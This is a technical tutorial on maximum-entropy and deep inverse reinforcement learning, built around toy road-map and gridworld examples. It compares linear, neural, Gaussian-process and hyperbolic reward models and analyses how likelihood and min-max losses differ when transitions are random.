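# Deep maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning: training a neural reward function from demonstrations

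## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and the linear maximum-entropy method

Maximum-entropy deep inverse reinforcement learning uses recordings of an expert's behaviour to infer a reward function that would account for it. A neural network takes a description of each situation the expert might be in and outputs a number, the reward for being there. Training adjusts the network's weights until a planner that pursues these rewards with some randomness visits each situation about as often as the expert did. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) introduced the method as a generalisation of an older one, in which the reward is a weighted sum of quantities that a person chose in advance. Most of its techniques come from that older method, which *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) developed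 to model the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh.

### Why infer a reward

In reinforcement learning, a designer normally writes down a reward, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Writing down the reward is often the hard part. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took highway driving as their example. A driver keeps a safe following distance, stays off the kerb and well away from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they did not believe they could confidently assign weights to these aims, and they reported that engineers tend to tweak a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Demonstrating good driving is much easier, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the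 reward from such demonstrations.

A more direct way to use a demonstration is to copy it. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to fit a rule for choosing actions to the recorded actions, without inferring a reward. This is enough for many purposes, but it causes problems when circumstances change. For example, if we know only that a driver turned left at a certain junction, we can't predict what she would do if roadworks blocked the turn. We could work it out if we knew how much she dislikes slow local roads. Abbeel and Ng held that the reward is the most succinct and transferable definition of a task, though they offered this as a presupposition of the whole field of reinforcement learning rather than a tested result.

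Economists infer preferences from choices for much the same reason. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been among the highest in the world. The rate has varied so little that a summary of past purchases is a poor guide to what a tax cut would do. A model that first estimates what car buyers want can simulate the cut. Google Maps used IRL with a similar aim, inferring travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips in order to recommend better routes. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application of IRL.

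### A small road map

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice made up of states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward. For Ziebart and colleagues, a state was a road segment and an action was a turn from one segment onto another. Their map of the Pittsburgh area had over 300,000 states and 900,000 actions. The transition probabilities give the chance of landing in each state after each action. A road map gives a deterministic MDP, because a driver who turns onto a street is then on that street. Many MDPs also have a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces rewards more the later they arrive. For trips that end, γ can be 1. In IRL, everything in the MDP is given except the reward.

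A much smaller map is enough to define the remaining terms. Suppose a driver travels from home to her office. She can take the motorway all the way, which is six miles. Or she can drive two miles on Elm Street, a local road, to the river, then take either the north bridge or the south bridge to the office. Either bridge route adds another two miles of local road.

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state, for instance "from home, take the motorway with probability 0.6". A trajectory is one complete sequence of states and actions. Only three are possible on this map. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory of the expert. Suppose there are ten demonstrations: six by the motorway, three over the north bridge and one over the south bridge.

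The state visitation frequency μ(s) is the expected number of visits to state s per trajectory. Counting visits over the ten demonstrations gives the demonstrated frequencies, μ_D. A feature is a number that describes a state. The two features here are miles of motorway and miles of local road.

| State | μ_D | Motorway miles | Local miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Motorway | 0.6 | 6 | 0 |
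| Elm Street | 0.4 | 0 | 2 |
| North bridge | 0.3 | 0 | 2 |
| South bridge | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| Office | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The feature expectation is the expected sum of a feature along a trajectory. To get it, multiply each state's features f(s) by its visitation frequency and add up:

F = Σ_s μ(s) f(s)

For this driver F is 3.6 miles of motorway and 1.6 miles of local road per trip.

### Too many rewards fit

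If every state on the map has a reward of zero, every policy is optimal, including the driver's, so this reward fits the demonstrations perfectly. Any other constant reward also makes every policy optimal when all trajectories have the same length, or when they are infinite and rewards are discounted. (On a map where trips end at the office, a constant negative reward per segment favours routes with fewer segments, so zero is the only constant reward that makes every policy optimal.) Ng and Russell, who introduced IRL in 2000, called this problem degeneracy. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, they proposed heuristics that choose a reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible.

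That remedy requires an optimal expert. The driver on the small map uses all three routes. If one route had a strictly higher total reward than the others, an optimal driver would always take it, so her behaviour is optimal only under rewards that make the three routes tie. A tie doesn't explain why the split is six, three and one. Ziebart and colleagues raised essentially this objection to maximum margin planning, a later, similar method. That method has trouble when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives, which often happens when experts are imperfect.

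### Matching feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng got round the ambiguity by asking for less. They wanted a policy that does as well as the expert, whether or not anyone ever finds out what the expert's reward was. Assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(s) = w·f(s), with weights w that nobody but the expert has. The expected return of a policy π, meaning the total reward it can expect to collect, is then

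Σ_s μ_π(s) w·f(s) = w·F(π)

This expression depends on the policy only through its feature expectations. So a policy with the same feature expectations as the expert earns the same return under every w, including the true one. Suppose the driver's true reward is −1 per motorway mile and −3 per local mile. Her average trip earns −3.6 − 4.8 = −8.4, and so does that of any other driver who averages 3.6 motorway miles and 1.6 local miles per trip.

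If the two vectors of feature expectations are within a distance ε of each other and the length of w is at most 1, the returns differ by at most ε. Abbeel and Ng calculated how many demonstrations are enough to estimate the expert's feature expectations to a given accuracy. With k features, this number grows roughly as k log k and does not depend on the number of states, which helps when the states are 300,000 road segments.

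Their algorithm proposes a reward at each step, finds the best policy for it, and stops once some mixture of the policies found so far has feature expectations close enough to the expert's. They state explicitly that none of the proposed rewards has to be the expert's.

### Choosing among the matches by maximum entropy

Matching feature expectations does not determine a unique distribution over routes. On the small map, any distribution that gives the motorway probability 0.6 and the two bridges a combined 0.4 has the right feature expectations. The driver's own split of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 meets this condition, and so does a split of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, which never uses the south bridge.

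Ziebart and colleagues made this choice using the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957. The principle selects the distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out, among those that satisfy the constraints. Any other choice would build in a preference that the constraints do not require. On the map, the maximum-entropy distribution is 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Its entropy is 0.95 (in natural units), compared with 0.90 for the driver's own split and 0.67 for the one that avoids the south bridge. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also mention a more formal defence. If an adversary may pick the true distribution from all those consistent with the data, the maximum-entropy distribution minimises the expected log loss.

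For deterministic transitions, the distribution that maximises entropy subject to matching always has the same form:

P(trajectory) = exp(total reward of the trajectory) / Z, with r(s) = θ·f(s)

Here Z is the sum of the exponentials over all trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1, and θ is a vector of weights, one per feature. The weights enter the derivation as multipliers that enforce the matching constraints, but they serve as reward weights. Trajectories with equal total reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a trajectory's probability by e, about 2.7. Every possible trajectory has a nonzero probability, so the model allows for an expert who sometimes errs. Gleave and Toyer consider this important for modelling people.

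On the map the motorway has to be three times as likely as either bridge route, so

6θ_motorway − 4θ_local = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

This is one equation in two weights, so infinitely many pairs satisfy it, such as a motorway weight of 0 and a local weight of about −0.27 per mile. In this case, maximum entropy determines a single distribution over routes but not a single reward.

The formula needs to change when transitions are random, because the entropy of whole trajectories also includes the randomness of the environment. Gleave and Toyer recommend causal entropy, which measures only the randomness of the expert's choices.

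### Soft values and the soft-optimal policy

A distribution over whole trajectories is awkward to compute with, since the number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length. Fortunately the same distribution follows from choices made one state at a time. Ordinary planning assigns each action a value Q, the reward now plus the value of where the action leads, and gives each state the value of its best action. The maximum-entropy version replaces that maximum with a smoother function:

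Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

π_θ(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

In these equations, s′ is the next state and the expectation is over the transition probabilities. V, the soft value of a state, is never below the largest Q, and it rises when there are several good actions instead of one. The policy π_θ is soft-optimal, meaning that it has the highest expected reward plus entropy of all policies. Gleave and Toyer derive the three equations, known as the soft Bellman equations, from the matching problem. Rawat and Rust show that econometricians derive closely related equations by assuming that each option carries a random bonus that only the decision maker can see.

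To apply these equations to the map, we can use weights of 0 for the motorway and −0.27 for local roads, with γ = 1 and a value of 0 at the office. Elm Street and each bridge have a reward of −0.55, so both crossings from Elm Street have Q = −1.10. An ordinary planner would give Elm Street the value −1.10, but its soft value is higher by log 2, at −0.41, because there are two equally good ways on. From home, the driver's options therefore have values of 0 for the motorway and −0.41 for Elm Street, which the third equation turns into probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. At the river, each bridge gets half of the 0.4. This gives the same trajectory probabilities as before without listing the trajectories.

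The added log 2 affects how probable each route is. An earlier family of models leaves it out. In those models the driver chooses each action with probability proportional to exp Q*, where Q* is the ordinary value with the hard maximum. Ziebart and colleagues illustrated the consequence with an example much like this map. If three routes have the same reward and two of them share their first street, the earlier models give the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each, while the maximum-entropy model gives each a third. In the earlier models a route loses probability just because it passes through junctions, and the best policy under a reward may not be the most probable one.

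### Fitting the weights

It remains to find θ. Maximising entropy under the matching constraints turns out to be the same as choosing the θ that gives the demonstrations the highest probability. Write L for the average log-probability of a demonstration and μ_θ for the visitation frequencies of the soft-optimal policy. The gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises L fastest, is

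∇L(θ) = F_D − F_θ = Σ_s (μ_D(s) − μ_θ(s)) f(s)

The gradient is the feature expectation of the demonstrations minus that of the model. With both weights at zero, the model gives the three routes equal probability, so its averages are 2 miles of motorway and 2.67 miles of local road. The driver's averages are 3.6 and 1.6. The gradient is therefore +1.6 for the motorway weight and −1.07 for the local one, and a step along it makes motorway miles more rewarding and local miles less so. When the gradient is zero, the feature expectations match and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies. For deterministic MDPs the problem is also convex, so gradient steps cannot get stuck in a local optimum that is worse than the global one.

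Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on the GPS traces of 25 Yellow Cab drivers, recorded over twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles. They discarded about 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too circular, trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403. Each road segment had 22 features describing its road type, speed, number of lanes and the kind of turn involved. Given a trip's start and destination, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. The figure was 72.4% for the fastest route by estimated travel time, 75.3% for maximum margin planning and 77.7% for the best variant of the exp Q* models.

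The last of those gaps is only about one percentage point, though it is reported as statistically significant. The gain in the probabilities is larger. The average log-probability of a recorded trip was −6.85 under maximum entropy and −7.91 under the exp Q* model, so a typical trip was nearly three times as probable under maximum entropy. These probabilities probably matter more than the single best route for a system that predicts where a driver is heading.

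### The features someone has to supply

The methods so far assume that someone has already supplied features in which the reward is a weighted sum. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds for rewards of that form. They showed that when the form is slightly wrong, the loss in performance is at most proportional to the largest error the weighted sum makes in any state. This bound is weak if the weighted sum is badly wrong in even one state.

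The small map has an example of this. Its driver took the north bridge three times as often as the south bridge, but the fitted model assigns them equal probability. After fitting, μ_D − μ_θ is still +0.1 at the north bridge and −0.1 at the south bridge. Both states have the same features, two miles of local road, so the two terms cancel in the gradient and the weights don't change. The map's two features don't capture whatever she likes about the north bridge, so no function of them, however flexible, could recover her preference. That would require a feature that differs between the bridges.

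In other cases the features are sufficient, but a weighted sum of them can't represent the reward. The Pittsburgh model adds a weight for left turns to weights for the different types of road, so a left turn changes the reward by the same amount on a quiet residential street as on a busy four-lane road. A designer can add a feature for left turns on four-lane roads, and another for the same turn where the speed limit is high, but this only works for combinations the designer thought of. Wulfmeier and colleagues observe that a linear reward is suitable in some settings but inadequate when no weighted sum of the given features comes close to the true reward. Their method doesn't require the reward to be a weighted sum of those features.

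## Replacing the weighted sum of features with a neural network

In deep maximum-entropy IRL, the reward of a state is

r(s) = g(f(s), θ)

where f(s) is the state's feature vector, as before, and g is a neural network with weights θ. The network is a chain of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (the bias) and usually passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. The last layer has one unit, and its output is the reward.

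The older linear method is the smallest network of this kind, with a single output unit that connects to every feature and computes θ·f(s) without a bias or nonlinear function. Wulfmeier and colleagues point out that training this network by backpropagation, the standard way of working out how each weight affects a network's output, reproduces linear maximum-entropy IRL exactly.

Adding a hidden layer between the features and the output lets features interact. Take the left turns that a weighted sum could not handle. Let L be 1 for a left turn and B be 1 on a four-lane road, with both 0 otherwise. Suppose a left turn is worth −1 to the driver on a quiet street and −3 on a four-lane road, and everything else is worth 0. One hidden unit is enough:

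h = max(0, L + B − 1)

r = −L − 2h

The unit h equals 1 only when both features equal 1. Training also sets the weights inside h, so nobody has to design it by hand. A reward network with a linear output unit therefore still computes a weighted sum of features, but training constructs those features.

With a neural network reward, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee that a policy with the expert's feature expectations earns the expert's return no longer holds for the original features. Two drivers can each make one left turn and use one four-lane segment per trip, so that their feature expectations are identical, and still earn different returns. The first turns left on the four-lane road, for a return of −3, and the second on a quiet street, for a return of −1. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell drop feature matching for this reason when the reward is nonlinear. Two drivers who visit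 each state as often as each other still earn the same return, whatever the reward of each state.

### What a network adds to a table of states

The linear method can already represent any reward that depends only on the state if each state has its own indicator feature, which is 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else. The weight on each feature is then the reward for that state. A neural network can't represent more state rewards than this, and with ordinary features it can represent fewer, because it has to give the same reward to any two states with the same features.

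On the small commute map, the table would even solve the two-bridge problem. It would give the north bridge a reward ln 3 ≈ 1.10 higher than the south bridge's and exactly reproduce the driver's split of six, three and one.

A table of state rewards is unreliable outside the demonstrations. The gradient for a state's own weight is μ_D(s) − μ_θ(s). If the driver never visited a street, this is −μ_θ(s), so training can only lower that street's reward, whether she dislikes the street or had no errand there. The table has no entries for streets in another town. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun rejected fitting each state's reward directly because the result would probably lack meaningful structure and would not carry over to new state spaces.

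Shared features avoid this problem. A demonstrated trip down one quiet street changes weights that also set the reward of every other quiet street, including those missing from the demonstrations. The linear model generalises in this way too, but each feature must have the same weight everywhere. A neural network removes that restriction, though it still relies on the assumption that states with similar features have similar rewards.

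### Earlier ways to build the features

Several earlier methods learned nonlinear rewards from shared features. Each builds its own features and then combines them, and the methods differ mainly in which features they build.

MMPBoost extends maximum margin planning, which looks for costs (negative rewards) that make the demonstrated path cheaper than every alternative by a margin. Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, begin with a weighted sum of the given features. They lower the cost of cells off the demonstrated path, to make the task harder, and find the cheapest path. The feature vectors along this planned path become positive examples, and those along the demonstrated path become negative ones. A classifier learns to tell the two apart, and its output for every cell of every map becomes a new feature. Then the cycle repeats. After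 T rounds the cost is

c(f) = w·f + Σ_t w_t h_t(f)

where h_t is the classifier from round t. Unlike a network, which adjusts all its layers together, MMPBoost leaves the earlier classifiers as they are and adds another.

In one test, a person drew paths on a greyscale overhead photograph. The features were the brightness of each cell, five blurred versions of it and a constant. The best weighted sum gave nearly the same high cost everywhere, so the planner went almost straight to the goal. The first feature that boosting added mostly detected roads, and the resulting paths matched the human ones well.

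Irrelevant features cause more difficulty. In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) ran MMPBoost on a simulated highway with many distracting features. Its misprediction rate was 27.2%, compared with 27.0% without boosting. They attributed this to the lack of a feature-selection step and to classifiers that compare only two paths instead of considering the whole state space. They were comparing MMPBoost with their own method, which had a misprediction rate of 22.9%.

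LEARCH, the successor to MMPBoost, adds its corrections to the logarithm of the cost:

c(f) = exp(Σ_t α_t h_t(f))

Each h_t is a regression function, positive where the cost should rise and negative where it should fall, and α_t is a step size. The exponential keeps every cost above zero, which fast route planners such as A* require. Ratliff and colleagues report hundreds of kilometres of autonomous driving over rough terrain with this approach. But LEARCH returns a single deterministic policy, so it gives no probabilities for the routes of a driver who sometimes takes the bridge and sometimes the motorway.

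The 2010 alternative from Levine and colleagues, known as FIRL, constructs logical conjunctions, such as "left turn and four lanes". A later Bayesian version, BNP-FIRL, has the reward

r(f) = θ·Φ(f)

where each entry of Φ(f) is 1 if all the conditions in one conjunction hold and 0 otherwise. This suits the left-turn example perfectly. But a reward of this form is piecewise constant, so it can follow a gradual change only in steps, and some simple rules need a great many conjunctions.

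Counting is one such rule. In Binaryworld, a test grid that Wulfmeier and colleagues designed, every cell is red or blue. A cell's reward is positive if exactly four of the nine cells in the 3×3 block around it are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. Wulfmeier and colleagues put the number of conjunctions needed at 2⁹ = 512, one for each colour pattern. (In fact 252 would do, since all the other patterns have a reward of zero.) A network can manage with four hidden units. If c is the number of blue cells,

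r = max(0, c − 3) − 3 max(0, c − 4) + 3 max(0, c − 5) − max(0, c − 6)

is 1 when c is four, −1 when c is five and 0 for every other count. Each unit can compute c for itself by giving all nine inputs a weight of 1.

Gaussian process IRL (GPIRL), which Levine, Popović and Koltun published in 2011, stores a set of n feature vectors f_1, …, f_n and learns a reward for each. It infers the reward of any other state from its similarity to the stored points:

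r(f) = k(f)ᵀ K⁻¹ u

The vector u holds the n learned rewards, k(f) the similarities between f and each stored point, and K the similarities among the stored points themselves. The basic similarity function is

k(f, f′) = β exp(−½ Σ_i Λ_i (f_i − f′_i)²)

where β sets the overall scale. Training also adjusts Λ_i, the relevance of feature i, which helps GPIRL to ignore distracting features.

In GPIRL, Levine and colleagues build and invert K at every training step, and the inversion takes time proportional to n³, where n is the number of stored points. They keep n well below the number of states by storing only the states that appear in the demonstrations and some random ones. Wulfmeier and colleagues say that every query also takes cubic time, but this seems to be an overestimate. K⁻¹u is fixed after training, so a program can compute it once and then compute only n similarities for each new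 state. The time per state still grows with n, whereas a network of fixed size takes the same time per state regardless of the number of demonstrations.

The similarity function also limits which rewards are easy to learn. The basic version favours rewards that change smoothly with the features, and Levine and colleagues offer a modified version for rewards with flat regions and sharp edges. Binaryworld is awkward for GPIRL because changing one cell from red to blue changes only one of the nine features but can turn the best pattern into the worst.

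### Convolutional networks and reward maps

In the first version of their paper, *Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Wulfmeier and colleagues used an ordinary network with two hidden layers of three units each. They chose its size by checking how probable it made held-out demonstrations. With Binaryworld's nine inputs, a network of this size has only 46 weights and biases.

The later version of the paper uses a fully convolutional network, a type common in image processing. A grid of states has the same layout as an image, with a feature vector in each cell instead of a colour. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every cell. If all the filters have width one, each cell's reward depends only on its own features, which is equivalent to running one small network separately on every state. Wulfmeier and colleagues used width-one filters for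 most of their comparisons because the other methods also used the features of a single state.

A wider 3×3 filter combines a cell's features with those of its eight neighbours. Cells at the edge of the map lack some neighbours, so the layer pads the border with extra values. The output is then a reward map of the same size as the input, with the one reward per state that the planner needs. Such a network could distinguish the two bridges if their surroundings differed, for example if the north bridge ran past a park.

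Wulfmeier and colleagues also tried wider filters instead of designed features. The input recorded only which objects were in each cell, and the network had five layers, with 3×3 filters in the first two. Together, those two layers let a cell's reward depend on a 5×5 block of cells, which is more than enough for Binaryworld. In Objectworld, an older test grid, the reward depends partly on coloured objects up to three cells away, so if the other three layers had width-one filters, the network could only approximate it. Because it had more weights, the network also needed more demonstrations to match the accuracy it had reached with designed features.

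### What the universal approximation theorem guarantees

Wulfmeier and colleagues also appeal to the fact that neural networks are universal approximators. In the usual form of the theorem, a network with a single hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function to within any margin of error, everywhere on a closed and bounded range of inputs. So every continuous reward function of the features has a reward network that approximates it this closely.

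The theorem does not imply that training will find that network. In the left-turn example, suppose the hidden unit starts as h = max(0, L + B − 3). L + B is at most 2, so h is 0 for every state. Small changes to the weights inside h leave it at 0, so their gradient is zero and training never changes them. The model stays linear in L and B, even though h needs only a different bias. Linear rewards do not have this problem in deterministic MDPs, where the fit is convex. Wulfmeier and colleagues guarded against bad starting points by training from several random ones, as Levine and colleagues did for GPIRL.

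A few network units can represent some rewards that would otherwise need hundreds of conjunctions or stored points. This is a better reason to prefer networks than universality, since a table of states can also represent every state reward. The universal approximation theorem also does not specify how many units or demonstrations are enough.

### A distance in place of a network

The maximum-entropy likelihood does not require any particular form of reward, so other functions can take the network's place. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, for instance, paired one approximate likelihood with both a weighted sum and a Gaussian process. Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a much more restricted form than a network. Training learns a single point θ in the space of features,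 and a state's reward falls with its distance d from that point:

r(s) = −½ d(f(s), θ)²

With ordinary Euclidean distance this is close to the linear model. The square expands to θ·f − ½‖f‖² − ½‖θ‖², so each feature still makes its own separate contribution. The hyperbolic version measures distance in a curved space instead. For curvature −1,

d = arcosh(f₀θ₀ − f·θ), with f₀ = √(1 + ‖f‖²) and θ₀ = √(1 + ‖θ‖²)

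The square root mixes all the features, so the effect of one depends on the values of the others.

Objectworld shows why this might help. Its reward is +1 near objects of two particular colours, −1 near the first colour only and 0 far from the first colour. Moving away from the first colour therefore lowers the reward if the second is nearby and raises it if not, and no sum of separate contributions from the two colours can reproduce this. The hyperbolic reward can at least rank the three cases correctly. With the distances to the two colours as features, 0 for near and 10 for far, the point θ = (0.88, 0.60) gives about −0.4 near both, −3.0 far from the first colour and −4.1 near the first colour only.

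On 32×32 Objectworlds, with 16 repeats, Rusu and colleagues found that the hyperbolic rewards led to better policies than linear, Euclidean and neural-network rewards, including on new object layouts. They did not test GPIRL, a notable gap because it had already done well on Objectworld with few demonstrations.

They also modelled visitors walking around a ceramics gallery at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art. The features were the distances to 13 exhibits and the visitor's two coordinates. A hyperbolic reward with 15 parameters predicted the paths best, ahead of a neural network with 1,601. But this is weak evidence, because there were only 26 recorded paths, 18 for training and four for the final test. The fitted hyperbolic reward also had interactions between exhibits, which were stronger for pairs that the same visitors tended to approach (a correlation of 0.52). Rusu and colleagues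 say that such joint dependence on several features is unique to their model. This can't be right in general, since the left-turn network has it with one hidden unit, though their own fitted network showed little of it.

All the hyperbolic results also rely on an approximate gradient. The exact gradient multiplies each state's features by d/sinh(d), which shrinks as the state gets further from θ. Rusu and colleagues drop the division by sinh(d) because dividing makes the contribution of distant states vanish, but the remaining factor, d, grows with distance. Training therefore gives the most weight to the states that the exact gradient weights least, and it may not end at the most likely θ.

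Having few parameters can't fully explain the museum result, because the Euclidean reward also has 15 parameters and predicted the paths less well. But the neural network in the comparison was unusually large for 18 training paths. Wulfmeier and colleagues started from two layers of three units, which would have 64 weights and biases with 15 inputs. Rusu and colleagues do not report a network of that size.

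## The loss and what it measures

To train a reward network, we need a number that measures how well its rewards account for the demonstrations. Wulfmeier and colleagues start from Bayes' rule and look for the network weights θ that are most probable given the demonstrations D. This is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation, and it means maximising

log P(D | r) + log P(θ)

The first term is the log-probability of the demonstrations if the expert's reward is r, the network's output. The second is the log-probability of the weights under a prior, a distribution we choose before seeing any demonstrations.

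For Wulfmeier and colleagues the prior term is weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. This amounts to assuming that each weight comes from a normal distribution centred on zero. If its variance is σ²,

log P(θ) = −‖θ‖² / 2σ² + constant

The gradient of this term is −θ/σ², so each training step pulls every weight slightly towards zero. On the small commute map, many pairs of weights, including the earlier 0 and −0.27, fit the driver's routes equally well. With a very weak prior, training converges to the pair closest to zero, which is about +0.13 per motorway mile and −0.08 per local mile.

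The data term is a sum over demonstrations, so it grows with their number, while the prior term stays the same. A program that works with averages per demonstration, such as visitation frequencies, therefore has to divide the weight decay by the number of demonstrations to get the MAP estimate. Wulfmeier and colleagues do not report the strength of their weight decay, and their printed algorithm omits it from the update step.

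### The probability of a demonstration when outcomes are random

To compute P(D | r) we need a model of how the expert behaves under a given reward. Wulfmeier and colleagues quote the formula that Ziebart and colleagues used for taxi routes, in which the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. This is fine for a road map. If transitions are random, the obvious extension is to multiply by their probabilities:

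P(trajectory) ∝ (product of its transition probabilities) × exp(total reward)

Gleave and Toyer use RiskyPath, a four-state example simplified from Ziebart's thesis, to show what goes wrong. A safe path leads from the start through a middle state to a goal with a reward of 1. A shortcut leads straight to the goal half the time and to a state with a reward of −100 the other half. With γ = 1, the formula gives the safe path a weight of e ≈ 2.72, the successful shortcut half that, and the failed shortcut almost 0. Normalising these weights gives probabilities of about 2/3, 1/3 and 0. No policy could produce these probabilities, because the shortcut fails half the time.

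Under this formula, the penalty for a lucky outcome is only the negative logarithm of its probability, here log 2 ≈ 0.69, and a large enough reward can always offset it. Heavy discounting also favors the shortcut, which reaches the goal sooner. If rewards arrive on entering a state, the successful shortcut becomes the most probable trajectory once γ is below 1 − log 2 ≈ 0.31, even though the shortcut's expected return is −49.5.

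The formula would also distort an inferred reward. Suppose an expert always takes the safe path because she fears the −100. Lowering the bad state's reward further in the model hardly changes the 1/3, because the successful shortcut doesn't pass through that state. The model can fit her behaviour only by giving the middle state a high reward, even though she may not care about that state.

The soft Bellman equations avoid this because they average over the possible next states before comparing actions. The shortcut then has Q = −49.5 and the safe path has Q = 1, so the soft-optimal policy takes the shortcut with probability about 10⁻²².

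Behind the two models are two different entropies. The entropy of whole trajectories splits into

causal entropy + entropy of the transitions

Causal entropy sums the uncertainty of each of the expert's actions given the current state. Total entropy also includes the uncertainty of the transitions, so a model that maximises it is biased towards actions with uncertain outcomes. In 2010, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey therefore proposed maximising causal entropy alone. In a deterministic environment, the transitions add no entropy and the two approaches agree.

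The 2015 paper gives the trajectory formula, but its planning algorithm averages over next states, so it computes the causal policy. From here on, P(D | r) means the probability of D under that policy.

### Two losses and the luck between them

The log-probability of a demonstration is the sum of the log-probabilities of its transitions and of its actions. The transitions don't depend on the reward, so we can drop them. Changing the sign gives the likelihood loss, which we average over the demonstrations:

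likelihood loss = −Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

Econometricians commonly fit their closely related choice models by maximum likelihood too, as Rawat and Rust describe. Much of the IRL literature instead uses the min-max loss, again averaged over the demonstrations:

min-max loss = V(s_0) − Σ_t r(s_t)

The soft value V(s_0) is the highest expected reward plus entropy that any policy can achieve from the start state. The min-max loss is V(s_0) minus the reward the expert collected. It is called min-max because training minimises this difference over reward functions, and computing V(s_0) for each one involves maximising over policies.

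On the commute map with weights of 0 and −0.27, the soft value at home is 0.51 and the driver's average reward is −0.44 per trip, so the min-max loss is 0.95. The model assigns a probability of 0.6 to each of her six motorway trips and 0.2 to each of her four bridge trips, so the likelihood loss is −0.6 log 0.6 − 0.4 log 0.2, which is also 0.95.

To see why they agree, take γ = 1 and a value of 0 after the last step. By the soft Bellman equations, the log-probability of each action is

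log π_θ(a_t | s_t) = r(s_t) + E[V(s_{t+1})] − V(s_t)

If we add this up over a trajectory, the value of each state appears once with a minus sign, and its expectation one step earlier appears with a plus sign. They would cancel if the expected value of the next state were always equal to its actual value. Keeping track of the difference gives

Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | s_t) = Σ_t r(s_t) − V(s_0) + Σ_t (E[V(s_{t+1})] − V(s_{t+1}))

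or, after changing signs,

likelihood loss = min-max loss + Σ_t (V(s_{t+1}) − E[V(s_{t+1})])

The last sum measures the expert's luck, meaning how much better the states she reached were than the average of the states her actions could have led to. On a road map, transitions are deterministic, so there is no luck and the losses are equal. When transitions are random and the model has the right transition probabilities, luck averages to zero over infinitely many demonstrations, whatever policy the expert follows, but usually not over a finite set.

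When γ is below 1, the sum still telescopes if we multiply the log-probability at step t by γ^t. Gleave and Toyer call the result a discounted likelihood, and it no longer corresponds to a proper probability distribution over trajectories. Random starting states are another source of luck, but we can easily remove it by averaging V(s_0) over the demonstrations' starting states.

The 2015 algorithm mixes the two losses. Its loss line multiplies the expert's state-action frequencies by the log-probabilities of the actions, which gives the likelihood loss with the opposite sign. The next line gives the gradient with respect to the rewards as μ_D − μ_θ. This difference is the direction that reduces the min-max loss, because raising a state's reward raises V(s_0) in proportion to the model's visits to that state and raises the expert's collected reward in proportion to the expert's visits. The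 mismatch is harmless in a deterministic environment, but in a random one the algorithm reports the likelihood loss while reducing the min-max loss.

### A lucky demonstration

Suppose an expert can choose a safe action, which leads to state M, or a risky one, which leads to W or L with probability 1/2 each. The trajectory then ends. All three states start with a reward of 0, so the soft-optimal policy takes each action half the time. There is a single demonstration, in which the expert takes the risk and lands in W. The two losses suggest different changes to the rewards:

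| Direction that reduces | W | L | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood loss | +1/4 | +1/4 | −1/2 |
| Min-max loss | +3/4 | −1/4 | −1/2 |

The first row is the model's expected frequency of each outcome after the demonstrated action, minus its expected frequency before any choice. After the risky action, W and L are each expected half the time. Before the choice, W and L are each expected a quarter of the time and M half the time. W and L both rise because the expert chose the gamble but could not control its outcome.

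The second row is the visitation difference. The expert visited W once and the other two states never, so μ_D is (1, 0, 0), while μ_θ is (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). The reward at W now rises three times as fast as in the first row and the reward at L falls, although the demonstration contains no evidence that the expert prefers W to L. A second demonstration in which the expert took the risk and landed in L would give (−1/4, +3/4, −1/2), and the average of the two directions is the first row.

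If each state has its own freely adjustable reward, repeated steps make this much worse. Set the rewards of W, L and M to c, −c and 0. The risky action still has Q = 0, so the policy and the likelihood loss don't change as c grows. The min-max loss, however, is

log 2 − c

which has no lower bound. Training can go on widening the gap between W and L forever. Nor can the visitation difference reach zero, because no policy reaches W more than half the time and the demonstration reached it every time.

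More demonstrations slow this down but don't stop it. In 100 risky demonstrations, a split of 55 to 45 is ordinary chance variation. With that split, the min-max loss falls by 0.1 for each unit of c, compared with 1 before, and it still has no minimum. The slope would be zero only if the split were exactly even.

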